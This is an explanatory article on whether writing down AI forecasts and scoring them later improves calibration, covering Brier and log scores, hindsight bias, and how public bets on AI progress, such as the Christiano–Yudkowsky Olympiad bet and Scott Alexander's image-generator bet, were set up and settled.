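# Recording AI predictions in public and returning to them: does it improve calibration?

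## What is calibration, and why write a forecast down?

People who follow artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how fast it will improve and what it will do to the world, and some of them publish their forecasts as probabilities. For example, someone might give a 70% chance that an AI system will pass a named test before the end of next year. They agree in advance on the date, the measure and who will judge, then check the result on that date. "Prediction exchange" is a name for this practice both between two people, who trade forecasts through a bet or a written dialogue, and on a website where many people forecast the same questions.

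Writing forecasts down and returning to them is meant to help people better judge how much they know. A single outcome is weak evidence of how well they do this. If an event given a 70% chance doesn't happen, the forecaster may have been wrong or unlucky, since good 70% forecasts fail three times in ten. Telling the difference requires many forecasts and a way to score them together.

### Calibration and discrimination

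Calibration is the match between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. Of the events a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 70%, about 70% happen. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) imagine a weather forecaster in a city where it rains on half the days. By putting the chance of rain at 50% every morning, the forecaster is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A useful forecaster also needs discrimination, the ability to give high probabilities to events that happen and low probabilities to those that do not.

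The usual score reflects both qualities. It goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, who worked at the US Weather Bureau. For yes-or-no questions, write p for the stated probability and o for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Over n questions:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − o)²

The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who says 50% to everything is off by 0.5 each time and scores 0.25. A second forecaster always says 90% or 10%, and the answer they favour is right nine times in ten. Their gap is 0.1 nine times and 0.9 once, so they score (9 × 0.01 + 0.81) / 10 = 0.09. A third forecaster favours the same answers as the second but always says 100% or 0%, and scores 0.10.

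| Forecaster | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Says 50% to everything; half of it happens | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Says 90% or 10%; right nine times in ten | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Says 100% or 0%; right nine times in ten | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The middle columns use a classic decomposition, which *Proper Calibeating* (2026) describes along with its extension to other scores. The calibration part is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the frequency with which events given that probability came true. The refinement part is the scatter of the outcomes around that frequency, and it shrinks as the forecaster gets better at telling events apart. In the table, the third forecaster's false certainty adds only 0.01 to the score, while the first forecaster's score is 0.16 worse than the second's because the first does not tell events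 apart at all. A falling Brier score is therefore weak evidence of better calibration, since the forecaster may only have become better informed, and claims about calibration need the calibration figures.

In real data too, one forecaster can be better calibrated than another but have a worse Brier score. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, scored language models on 1,367 events from a prediction market and compared them with the market's prices, read as probabilities. The prices had a Brier score of 0.187. Llama 4 Scout, one of the weaker models, scored 0.219, not far from the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%, but its probabilities were slightly closer to the observed frequencies (an average gap of 0.060, against 0.069 for the market). Yang and colleagues also warn against comparing raw Brier scores for forecasts made at different distances from the event,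 because a question can be very uncertain a week ahead and almost settled a few hours before.

People can be well calibrated on average. Moore and colleagues analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 volunteers in a three-year contest on world politics. On average, the volunteers were 65.4% sure of the answer they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time. Their calibration was worse when they claimed to be certain, as those forecasts came true only 84% of the time.

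Published Brier scores can be misread because they use two different scales. Brier's own formula adds up the squared gaps for every possible answer, so a yes-or-no question counts once for "yes" and once for "no". The result runs from 0 to 2 and is exactly twice the score on the 0 to 1 scale. *RCProb* (2026) confirms this for the same convention in machine learning. Brier's example used ten real rain forecasts that scored 0.19, or 0.095 on the 0 to 1 scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster with no skill who had known that in advance and said 30% every time would have scored 0.42, or 0.21 on the 0 to 1 scale.

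### What exaggeration costs

Brier worried about forecasters who spend their effort on "playing the system" instead of on the weather. His score removes the temptation, and a line of algebra shows why. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is q but states p. The score they should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecast doesn't affect the first term. The second is a penalty for stating a probability other than the one the forecaster believes, and it is zero only when p equals q. A score with this feature is called a proper scoring rule because forecasters do best, on average, by being honest. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the true chance is 0.6. A forecaster who says 0.6 has an expected score of 0.24, compared with 0.40 for one who says 1 (lower is better).

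Many reasonable-looking scores fail this test. If the penalty is the unsquared gap between forecast and outcome, someone who believes an event has a 0.6 chance expects a penalty of 0.48 for forecasting 0.6 but 0.40 for forecasting 1, so the score rewards exaggeration. Counting how often forecasters were "right" also fails, because it treats forecasts of 0.6 and 1 as the same.

The main alternative to Brier's rule is the log score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A forecaster who gave the outcome 50% loses one bit, and one who gave it 25% loses two. When two forecasters disagree, one who gave the outcome twice the probability the other did loses one bit less. The log score is also proper. Someone who believes 60% and says so expects to lose 0.97 bits. If they say 90% instead, they expect to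 lose 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 3.32, or about 1.42 bits. If they say 100%, their expected loss is infinite, because they believe there is a 40% chance of an outcome to which they gave zero probability.

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open scores people with Brier's rule and the site Metaculus with the log score. They also point out that proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, however much data there is. In a made-up case, 99 of 100 events happen, and one forecaster gave every event a 99.99% chance while the other gave every event 95%. The bold forecaster wins on the Brier score (0.0100 against 0.0115), and the cautious one wins on the log score (a loss of 0.12 bits per question against 0.13). Which of them did better depends on how heavily one confident miss should be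 penalized, and they would have to agree on that before the results come in.

### Why memory will not do

Knowing an outcome changes a person's memory of what they expected, which makes it hard to compare the two and adjust without a written forecast. The classic evidence is in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a paper first published in 1975.

In the first of its three experiments, students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event and gave probabilities for four possible outcomes. One passage described a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence reporting that one of the outcomes had happened. Each of these groups was given a different outcome, so three of the four got a false report. Students without a report put British victory at 33.8% on average,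 compared with 57.2% for those who read that the British had won. Students without a report put Gurkha victory at 21.3%, compared with 38.4% for those who read that the Gurkhas had won. The two stalemate outcomes were also rated more likely by the groups who read that they had happened. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events and several groups of students. The reported outcome was given a higher probability in all 24, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

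People struggle to set aside an outcome they already know. In his second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students who had read a reported outcome to answer as if they did not know it. They still gave that outcome a probability 9.2 points higher than students who did not know it. In the third experiment, 94 students guessed how uninformed students had answered, and the difference was 8.7 points. Psychologists now call this hindsight bias.

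Replications of the second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public register of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants and a medium-sized effect, and two failures. One of the failures is *Hindsight Bias*, a preregistered study of 431 Brazilians that found no significant difference. The two failures have nearly identical subjects and wording, so they may be the same data counted twice. By contrast, *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022) found the effect both when people imagined not knowing an outcome and when they tried to recall their own earlier answers.

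Recalling one's own answers is much closer to what a forecaster does, and Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) tested it in an early study, *I Knew It Would Happen*. They asked students to give probabilities for fifteen possible outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 trip to China, fifteen of his trip to the Soviet Union, or both. Some time after each trip, they asked the same students, without warning, to recall those probabilities. About three-quarters of the students tended to recall higher figures than they had given for events they believed had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months, though that difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Students showed only a weak tendency to recall lower figures for events they believed had not happened.

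Students believed that 10% of the events they had originally given no chance had happened, as had 16% of those they had given a 5% chance. But hardly any of the events they remembered rating as unlikely had happened, so a student who wanted to learn from the exercise would have found little to correct. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, describing the experiment for intelligence analysts, adds that analysts rarely seem very surprised by the events they follow.

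Making a forecast did not protect people from the bias either. Fischhoff and Beyth also asked students who had made no predictions what they would have predicted, and their answers leaned the same way to about the same degree. So a forecast helps only if the forecaster writes down the number and later rereads it. Warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, according to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025). It is less clear how much the bias harms later forecasts. Researchers have long supposed that it makes people overconfident the next time, but Silverstein (2025), in *Hindsight and Numeric Confidence*, knew of no earlier evidence that it does.

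### Words instead of numbers

A written forecast is not much use if nobody can tell what it meant. In March 1951, an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped run the office that produced it, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he had in mind a chance of about 65%. *How likely is “likely”?* (Collins, 2018) quotes an account in which Kent's colleagues on the board gave figures from 20% to 80% when he asked them.

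When the CIA surveyed analysts and policy readers about such phrases, analysts most often read "serious possibility" as 60% and policy readers as 70%, but only about half of each group came within ten points of their group's most common answer. The two groups agreed slightly more on "might", which both most often read as 50%. But Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%, depending on context.

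That range makes the forecast nearly impossible to get wrong. The forecaster can claim to have warned of the event if it happens, and to have said only "might" if it doesn't. Tetlock and colleagues describe two other defences experts use when an outcome goes against them, that the event almost happened or that it will happen eventually. Giving a number and a date rules out the "eventually" defence. It is less effective against "almost", but the miss is at least on record when the forecaster makes that excuse.

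### Why AI is a hard case

The contest that Moore and colleagues studied had 344 questions by the end, chosen by its sponsors to have unambiguous criteria and, generally, to settle in less than a year. Three-quarters of the events in Yang and colleagues' data were about sport, where similar events recur often. Many of the AI questions people most want answered are about events that happen once, if at all. Fischhoff illustrated the difficulty with nuclear war in the 1960s. Someone can say that the chance was zero, 7% or 98.6% without being proved wrong, because the fact that no such war happened rules out only 100%. Forecasts about the arrival of human-level AI have the same problem, at least when each is considered on its own.

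A forecaster can get round this by asking smaller questions that come up more often, but then the definitions start to matter. Turning a vague claim into an event with a date, a measure and a judge is called operationalisation, and it is awkward to do for AI. If someone claims that AI will do most of a programmer's work by 2028, "most" could refer to hours or lines of code. If AI writes the code and programmers spend their days reviewing it, it is also unclear whether reviewing now counts as the work. Tetlock and colleagues complain that psychologists have "lots of wiggle room" in deciding what counts as a fair test of a theory, and people who argue about AI have at least as much. Two people may agree that a test is a fair proxy for general ability, but by the time a system passes it, the test may seem to measure only a narrow skill.

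Calibration is also harder to judge when outcomes are correlated. Suppose someone gives each of twenty AI events a 70% chance. If the events are independent, about fourteen should happen, give or take two, so even then the check is rough. But AI events tend to share causes. A better training method, or a shortage of chips, would move test scores, revenues and adoption in the same direction. If the average correlation between the outcomes is ρ, then n forecasts carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, twenty forecasts carry about as much information as three independent ones. Someone who does well on all twenty in a fast year may have been right about little more than the speed of progress, and a forecaster who expected a slow year could look badly calibrated because of that one mistake.

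## How do two people turn a disagreement about AI into a bet, and what does settling it show?

To bet on a disagreement about AI, two people need an event to which they assign clearly different probabilities, and the outcome has to be known soon enough for both to learn from it. Even people who disagree about almost everything can struggle to find one. In late 2021 Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, looked for one with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, and they found a question about a mathematics contest for school students.

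### The search for a disagreement

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how suddenly powerful AI would arrive. Christiano expected a visible run-up. He thought that slightly worse AI would already be earning a lot of money before AI transformed the economy, and that the measures many people were trying to improve would move fairly smoothly. Yudkowsky thought the decisive advance could arrive suddenly, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane did, and that nobody could have predicted the aeroplane from trends in travel. In one of their written chats, the two men and Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, tried to find a bet that would separate the two views. Christiano admitted that he wanted one partly out of frustration, because Yudkowsky kept saying that reality surprises people like Christiano.

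Cotra suggested taking a basket of performance measures and betting on how many would break above trend within two or three years. Yudkowsky doubted that this would work, because he and Christiano each believed their own view fitted the present-day world. If Yudkowsky pointed to a trend, Christiano would happily bet on it continuing, and Yudkowsky would protest, "No that is MY trend, you don't get to follow it". Yudkowsky also expected most benchmarks to stay on trend in the near term, partly because researchers aim at them. Their real disagreement was about the last stretch before AI transforms or ends the world, and the winner of a bet on that period would have little time to benefit from it.

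Yudkowsky offered some events that he would count in Christiano's favour, such as a company spending $10 trillion on training one model, or fairly good programmers earning $20 million a year. But Christiano's view did not commit him to a date for either, so he could never lose on them. Christiano took a greater risk by saying it would count significantly against his view if the AI company DeepMind beat its sister lab Google Brain at machine translation the next year by a factor of ten in computing power. When Yudkowsky tried this out on an imaginary case, several difficulties emerged. They would have to agree on which earlier system to compare against and whether the new one had a real market, and the company might never publish its computing costs.

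Christiano and Yudkowsky came close to a bet on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that an automated proof would come before the world economy was growing by a sustained 7% a year. Yudkowsky gave roughly 40% to 65%, depending on how much time was left, that a proof would come before the end of the world. They didn't pursue the bet because those are different events and Christiano then added that such a proof wouldn't surprise him much anyway. They also didn't agree on how much of the work an AI had to do for a proof to count as automated, so the two forecasts can't be scored against each other.

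Without agreed terms, Christiano and Yudkowsky also argued about evidence that was already in. When EfficientZero, a system that learns Atari video games, came out that autumn, Yudkowsky said in their published transcript that it was "straight-up falsifying" for Christiano's view of modern AI if the reported results were true. Neither man had said beforehand which Atari results would count against whose view.

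### 8% against 16%

The question they did agree on came from an online exchange that November, when Yudkowsky said he might be more optimistic than Christiano about computers proving theorems. A group of researchers had issued a "grand challenge" to build an AI that wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which has six problems, worth seven points each, split over two sessions of four and a half hours. Christiano at first put the chance of this happening by the end of 2025 below 4%. He raised it to 8% after going through ten years of past exams and finding that the bar for gold was often lower than he remembered. The forecasting site Metaculus also had it at about 8%. Yudkowsky said at least 16%, but that he would have to look into it before saying how much higher.

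In February 2022 Christiano, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, restated the predictions and gave Yudkowsky a last chance to revise his. They were predicting whether an AI built before the contest would win gold, under the contest's time limits, at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky's forecast of "at least 16%" can't be scored, so after emailing him Christiano announced that he would treat it as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the single hardest problem, for which Yudkowsky gave no number. Christiano defined the hardest problem as problem 6, or as problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics.

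They played for credit instead of money, measured in bits as the gap between their log scores.

If an AI wins gold: log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky

If no AI wins gold: log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits to Christiano

Christiano would therefore need to win seven or eight such bets to make up for losing one. The bet was also unlikely to teach anyone much. Christiano could expect to gain 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1, or 0.04 bits, if 8% was the right probability, and Yudkowsky could expect to gain 0.05 bits if 16% was right. If one person had said 1/3 and the other 2/3, whoever was right could have expected to gain a third of a bit. Christiano told a commenter that he would have loved to be closer to 50-50 himself.

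He also wrote down how a gold medal would change his other beliefs. His probability of transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as industrialisation did, would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%. His probability of a hard takeoff, a very fast jump from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it, would rise from 30% to perhaps 50%. Each change roughly doubles the odds (from 1:3 to 2:3, and from 3:7 to 1:1).

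These numbers also imply that winning the bet would have lowered his 25% estimate only slightly, though he didn't spell this out. If gold had an 8% chance and would have raised the estimate to 40%, then the estimate after four Olympiads without a gold must be low enough for the two cases, weighted by their probabilities, to average 25%. That gives (0.25 − 0.08 × 0.40) / 0.92, or about 24%.

Christiano also explained what a gold medal would not show. Theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate, so the bet did not test trend extrapolation. The field had also attracted little investment, so the bet would provide little evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, a question much closer to the original argument. A silver or bronze medal would not change his view at all.

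### What is one bit worth?

Christiano's post originally said that an onlooker who started out giving him and Yudkowsky equal weight should double Yudkowsky's weight if an AI won gold. A commenter thought the factor should be closer to 1.05, because neither man seemed to have spent much effort on the question. Christiano basically agreed and moved the passage to a footnote. He wrote that the bet compared what each of them thought after a few hours, while people want to know whose model of AI is right.

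He doubled his estimate, from under 4% to 8%, within a week of reading old exam papers and without any news about AI. That change was as large as the whole gap between him and Yudkowsky. If an evening or two with the papers could have closed the gap, it can't have had much to do with takeoff.

The question was also noisy because a gold depended partly on which problems were set. A commenter who had served on the jury of a similar contest pointed out that specialised programs could already handle most geometry and some kinds of equation, so in a year with a convenient paper, a machine might win gold while being very bad at problems that need ingenuity. Christiano had the same worry. He thought it fairly likely that one of the four Olympiads would have a paper that was easy for a machine, and this chance made up most of his 8%. He was more confident in his view about the hardest problems, but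 the rule for picking those had its own loopholes, and another commenter thought a machine would find the "hardest problem" easier than a gold.

### Settling the Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky had described slightly different events. Christiano meant an AI built before the contest, while Yudkowsky had talked about the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, which might include a system that took an old exam in December. The difference began to matter when other people bet on the outcome. A market titled *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* opened on Manifold, a site where people bet play money. When OpenAI announced stronger reasoning models, traders argued over whether a gold-medal score on the 2024 exam would count. Christiano said he would judge only by the 2025 Olympiad.

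In July 2025, before the results came in, he posted much longer clarifications. The AI could write its proofs in ordinary or formal language. Partial credit would not count, and the AI had to finish each day's problems within four and a half hours. A company could grade its own answers if the grading looked defensible. It could not make a hundred attempts and report the best, though a hundred companies could each make one. If nobody would say how long a system had run, and its design seemed to benefit from huge amounts of computing, he would assume it had exceeded the time limit. He added that he would probably have said 10% instead of 8% for a version that let AI attempt the 2025 paper until the end of the year. The market price was then 45%.

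Within days, Google and OpenAI both announced systems that had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) collects the details. The Olympiad's own coordinators graded Google's answers. Three former medallists graded OpenAI's, and all three had to agree. The mathematician Terence Tao declined to comment on any result if the company had not disclosed its methods in advance. He listed ways a company could make its results look better, such as submitting only the best of several attempts or saying nothing after a failure. Christiano's clarifications dealt with selective submission but not with unreported failures.

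A later comment under his 2022 post reports that the market resolved to "yes" with Christiano's confirmation, so Yudkowsky gets his bit. Christiano was right about the hardest problem, which under his rule was problem 6, because neither system solved it. The rule had already proved useful in 2024, when a Google DeepMind system reached silver standard and solved problem 6. That year problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so the rule made problem 3 the hardest, and the system failed to solve it. Christiano earned no credit for either year's result because Yudkowsky had never given a probability that an AI would solve the hardest problem.

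Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medal revealed almost nothing new about what AI could do. It relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team. The five problems that the systems solved rate between 5 and 25 on his scale, and only one other exam since 2000 had as many problems that easy. The sixth rates 50, which Chen calls "brutal". A Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 that May, and DeepMind's 2024 system had solved one rated 40, so the exam had no problems in the range that would have revealed a new ability. Epoch AI does credit the systems with reliability, because each got one submission and left no logical gaps.

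This is a good argument about what to learn from the medal in August 2025, but it has little bearing on the bet. The two forecasts date from the winter of 2021–22, so everything AI learned to do after that was part of what was being forecast. The argument is more relevant to the updates Christiano had promised. He had written that a gold in only some of the years, without a solution to the hardest problems, would move him in the same direction but by less. That is what happened, but he had given no figures for it.

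It is also unclear whether Christiano changed his view. Yudkowsky had written on the Manifold market that he expected the two of them to work out how the debate had settled, and that he hoped they would write it up. Neither appears to have published such an account, and there is no public sign that Christiano adopted his 40% or his 50%. The closest he came was a set of clarifications in July 2025, written before the result. He said his number had been too low partly because he had overestimated the difficulty of tasks in a field he knew, and partly because he wanted to stay consistent with his earlier answers. But he didn't think these were the main explanation, because public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. If so, that progress would have made an event he had put at 8% a close call. One person who returned to the 2022 post after the result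 had "lost track" of what views had produced the disagreement.

### Five pictures

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made a bet in June 2022 with much clearer terms and still had trouble settling it. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw the right objects but combined them wrongly. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected a few months of research to fix this. A commenter called Vitor replied that a fix would require real understanding of the world and that "truly solving this issue" might be as hard as building human-level AI.

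Alexander reprints the terms in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. On 1 June 2025, they would give the best available image generator five prompts, including the fox, a llama with a bell on its tail and a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball. The generator would make ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one image was correct "in every particular". If they disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would judge.

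Three months later, Alexander claimed victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Google's Imagen did not generate images of people, so he had replaced them with robots. He thought it had got the cat, the llama and the basketball right, if a robot in a little hat counted as a farmer. After his readers protested, Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge AI, asked his own graders to judge the pictures.

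Surge AI had ten people rate each image. Nine accepted the best picture of the cat. They split five to five on the llama, because what Alexander took for a bell could have been a globe attached to its rear, and none accepted the farmer. The company also showed people the pictures without the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts. In the sample of guesses it published, nobody mentioned a bell on a tail, a farmer or a cathedral. People see a farmer much more easily when they know one is supposed to be there, and more easily still when they have a bet on it. Alexander accepted the verdict, withdrew his claim and agreed to wait the full three years.

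By January 2024, readers in a prediction contest had predicted whether an AI would pass the test by the end of 2023, and market traders had put the chance that Chen would grant the win at 62%. Chen gave DALL-E 3 two out of five, and some of the traders were furious with him. By December 2024, Alexander would have given a newer version of Imagen three out of five, but he couldn't reach Chen for a ruling and let the bet continue. On 1 June 2025, ChatGPT's 4o model got all five right. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and put the ball's slightly orange look down to the yellow tint of the whole picture.

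Sources differ on the stake, but $100 is better supported than the $3,000 Surge AI reports. Alexander named no sum when he claimed victory in 2022, but his 2025 post quotes the original terms, in which the loser pays $100, and he ends it by asking Vitor for the money.

Alexander won the bet, but his first forecast was wrong. He had expected the problem to go away within a few months, and by his own count it took more than two years. The bet's result didn't reflect this error because he had three years to win.

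In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of today's AI, accepts that Alexander had met the terms of the bet, but not that AI had mastered "compositionality", the ability to build a whole correctly out of its parts. The five prompts had been public for three years, so they could have ended up in the training data. Marcus found new failures within a few minutes. He asked 4o for a stage with a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and two other figures, and it failed four times in a row. He offered Alexander another bet, that such counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

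Both have a point. Success on five known prompts is weak evidence of a general ability, and Alexander's post ends with a harder picture that 4o got wrong. But memorisation doesn't explain all of 4o's successes. Marcus reports that it correctly drew a nightclub scene in which a scientist balances a red basketball on a blue frisbee, which was not one of the old prompts. Marcus's proposal would need more precise terms before anyone could settle it, because "easy to find" could mean five minutes or an afternoon, and a determined critic can always make the next prompt longer.

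### Losing on badly chosen milestones

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who both study trends in AI, lost a bet and then publicly explained what was wrong with it. In April 2022, someone posted that there was a better than 30% chance that AI was three to seven years from "extremely dangerous" capabilities. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu listed seven milestones and offered to bet that no more than one would happen, at even odds up to the start of 2026 and at 3:1 in their favour up to the start of 2030.

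Four milestones were test results. AI had to score above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, above 90% on a set of competition mathematics problems called MATH, and above 80% on the hardest part of a programming test called APPS. It also had to win an Olympiad gold by Christiano's criteria. The other three were a training run on a billion dollars' worth of hardware (or an even larger amount of computation), a robot that could wash and stack dishes, and a Tesla that made less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles. The definitions were unusually careful. The one for the robot covered its error rate, its speed relative to a person, and whom to email in a dispute.

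Betting against Barnett on the 2030 version made sense only for someone who thought there was a better than 75% chance of two or more milestones being met. A reader pointed out that a person could agree with the entire original post, which claimed only a 30% chance of something more extreme, and still sensibly refuse. The small number of takers was therefore weak evidence of what people believed. Barnett himself thought he would probably lose the 2030 version. He accepted it because he was risking $500 to win $1,500, which is profitable on average if the chance of winning is above 25%. One person took that version, and another took the even-odds version at $500 a side.

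Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December 2023, both well before the first deadline. Barnett thought he hadn't strictly lost yet but was going to, and he didn't want to win on a technicality. His retrospective reviews each milestone. He had relied on what others said about the MATH benchmark and downloaded it only after a model did surprisingly well. He then found that a large share of the problems were routine, and that the low score he had taken as a sign of difficulty came from an old, small model. The programming test accepted some wrong answers. The billion-dollar training run needed only the existing trend to continue. He had also misjudged how far people drive, since most drivers cover far more than 100,000 miles in a lifetime. He still considered only the dishwashing robot a sound choice.

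When the MATH result first came in, Barnett said he had learned more from it about the dataset than about AI, and he brought his estimate for human-level AI forward by only a few years. That may have been fair, but someone who had lost the bet would say the same even if it weren't, and one of his opponents told him he should shift his estimate further. He eventually did, moving his median date for AI that radically transforms human life from around 2070 to 2047 over about two years. He still rejected the three-to-seven-year view because he saw a large gap between doing well on tests and changing the economy. The bet's terms didn't cover that gap, so each side could interpret the result in its own way.

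### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

In a bet of his own, Marcus tried to avoid the problem of narrow tests by including many different tasks. He made the bet in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the bet's ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027.

Four are tasks ordinary adults can do, such as following the plot of a new film or picking up an unfamiliar video game. Two need professional skill, namely writing sound legal briefs and writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The last four are at or beyond the limits of the best humans: writing Pulitzer-level books, writing Oscar-level screenplays, making Nobel-level discoveries, and turning mathematical proofs from the research literature into a form that a computer can check. Even if AI does everything in the first two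 groups, Brundage needs two of the last four to win.

If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus picks. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage picks. At those stakes, Brundage should want at least a 91% chance of winning, while Marcus should expect to come out ahead if he thinks Brundage has more than a 9% chance of losing. They added a note warning readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. They also pledged to donate the same amounts whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity. Neither states a probability, so nobody will be able to calculate in bits how much credit each deserves.

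The bet has about a year to run. Much will depend on the judges, whom the two men choose together and who may take months to decide. They have to determine which tasks are feasible at a modest cost, even if nobody has built a system to do them. The terms have already changed once, after a mathematician objected to the proof task. To pass it now, an AI must convert 20 papers out of 20, and the papers may rely only on results already in computer libraries. Other tasks could be just as awkward to judge. If Brundage offered a mathematical proof as a Nobel-level discovery, the judges would have to decide whether mathematics counts as science and how much of the work the AI did on its own.

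### What the terms have to cover

Most of these disputes were avoidable. The test that settles a bet should include material nobody has seen in advance. The Olympiad does, because it sets new problems every year. Alexander and Vitor could have asked Gwern to write five fresh prompts of similar difficulty on the day, which would have answered much of Marcus's objection. Barnett learned too late that it also helps to look closely at the test before naming a probability.

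The winner has to be paid while the money is still useful. Someone who expects a catastrophe gains nothing from a prize paid after it, as several readers told Barnett and Besiroglu. The economist Bryan Caplan avoided this problem in a bet with Yudkowsky by paying him at the start. Yudkowsky will pay him back with winnings if the world is still here in 2030. Long bets also tie up money that people could use elsewhere.

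A judge should have no stake in the answer, and the rule for deciding should not favour one side. The Manifold market on the Olympiad resolved to "yes" if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged success. One trader complained that this biased the market towards "yes", since one man's opinion was enough.

No list of edge cases will be complete. Someone who offered to take the 2030 bet against Barnett and Besiroglu wanted to void it if the major AI companies deliberately slowed down. After it emerged that OpenAI had held GPT-4 back for months to test it, another reader asked whether that counted as a deliberate slowdown and got no clear answer. Christiano's long list of rules became public more than three years after the bet, when people had already staked money on the market. He applied the rules to his own bet, apparently fairly, but writing them at the start would have been safer.

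Bettors most often leave out what each side will conclude from the result. Christiano is the exception, but even he gave no figures for the mixed result that occurred. Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus) briefly cover part of this in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*. They define a crash by the published revenue of three companies, including any quarter up to the end of 2026 in which Nvidia's data-centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion. Remmelt gives himself about a 25% chance of winning and Marcus gives him about 4%, so a crash would favour Remmelt's forecast by 2.6 bits and no crash would favour Marcus's by 0.36 bits. They also say that they disagree partly over whether AI products have found a lasting market. Marcus adds that if he loses, it will mostly be through some oddity such as fraud at one of the companies, so readers know in advance which kind of loss he would regard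 as bad luck.

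## What do people learn by returning to old AI conversations and scenarios?

A bet can settle who was right about an event without resolving the disagreement behind it, as happened with Christiano and Yudkowsky's Olympiad bet. Some forecasters also write down their reasons, either in a conversation with someone who disagrees or in a detailed story about the coming years, so readers can later check the reasons as well as the numbers. But a long text contains many claims, and usually nobody has agreed in advance which ones to judge it by.

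### Four, thirteen and forty years

In *AI Timelines* (November 2023), Habryka asked three forecasters when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI, gave a median of four years, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave 13, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI gave 40. Each had already spent hundreds of hours or more on the question, and they spent three more discussing in writing why they disagreed.

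Kokotajlo and Cotra used much the same model, in which the date depends on how much computation it takes to train a transformative AI and when companies will have that much. The model treats better algorithms as reducing the amount needed. Kokotajlo thought the amount was fairly small because he expected that a language model trained mostly on short tasks, with a little practice on long ones and a few years of tinkering, would be enough. Cotra agreed about the method but expected more difficulties along the way. Models were still bad at learning new skills from a few examples, they behaved erratically on strange inputs, and useful products had arrived about two years later than she had pictured. She gave roughly a 25% chance that AI would be able to replace remote workers within three or four years, compared with Kokotajlo's 50%. She pointed out that this gap amounted to one bit of evidence,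 which is easy to find somewhere and hard to argue about.

They also differed on how to allow for delays. Kokotajlo thought people underestimate how long things take when they imagine a project step by step, but not when they extend a trend. For example, nobody halves the slope of a decades-long trend in chip improvement to be safe. He could easily imagine the milestone arriving in 2025, so he doubled the wait and got 2027, but he saw no reason to add another 15 years.

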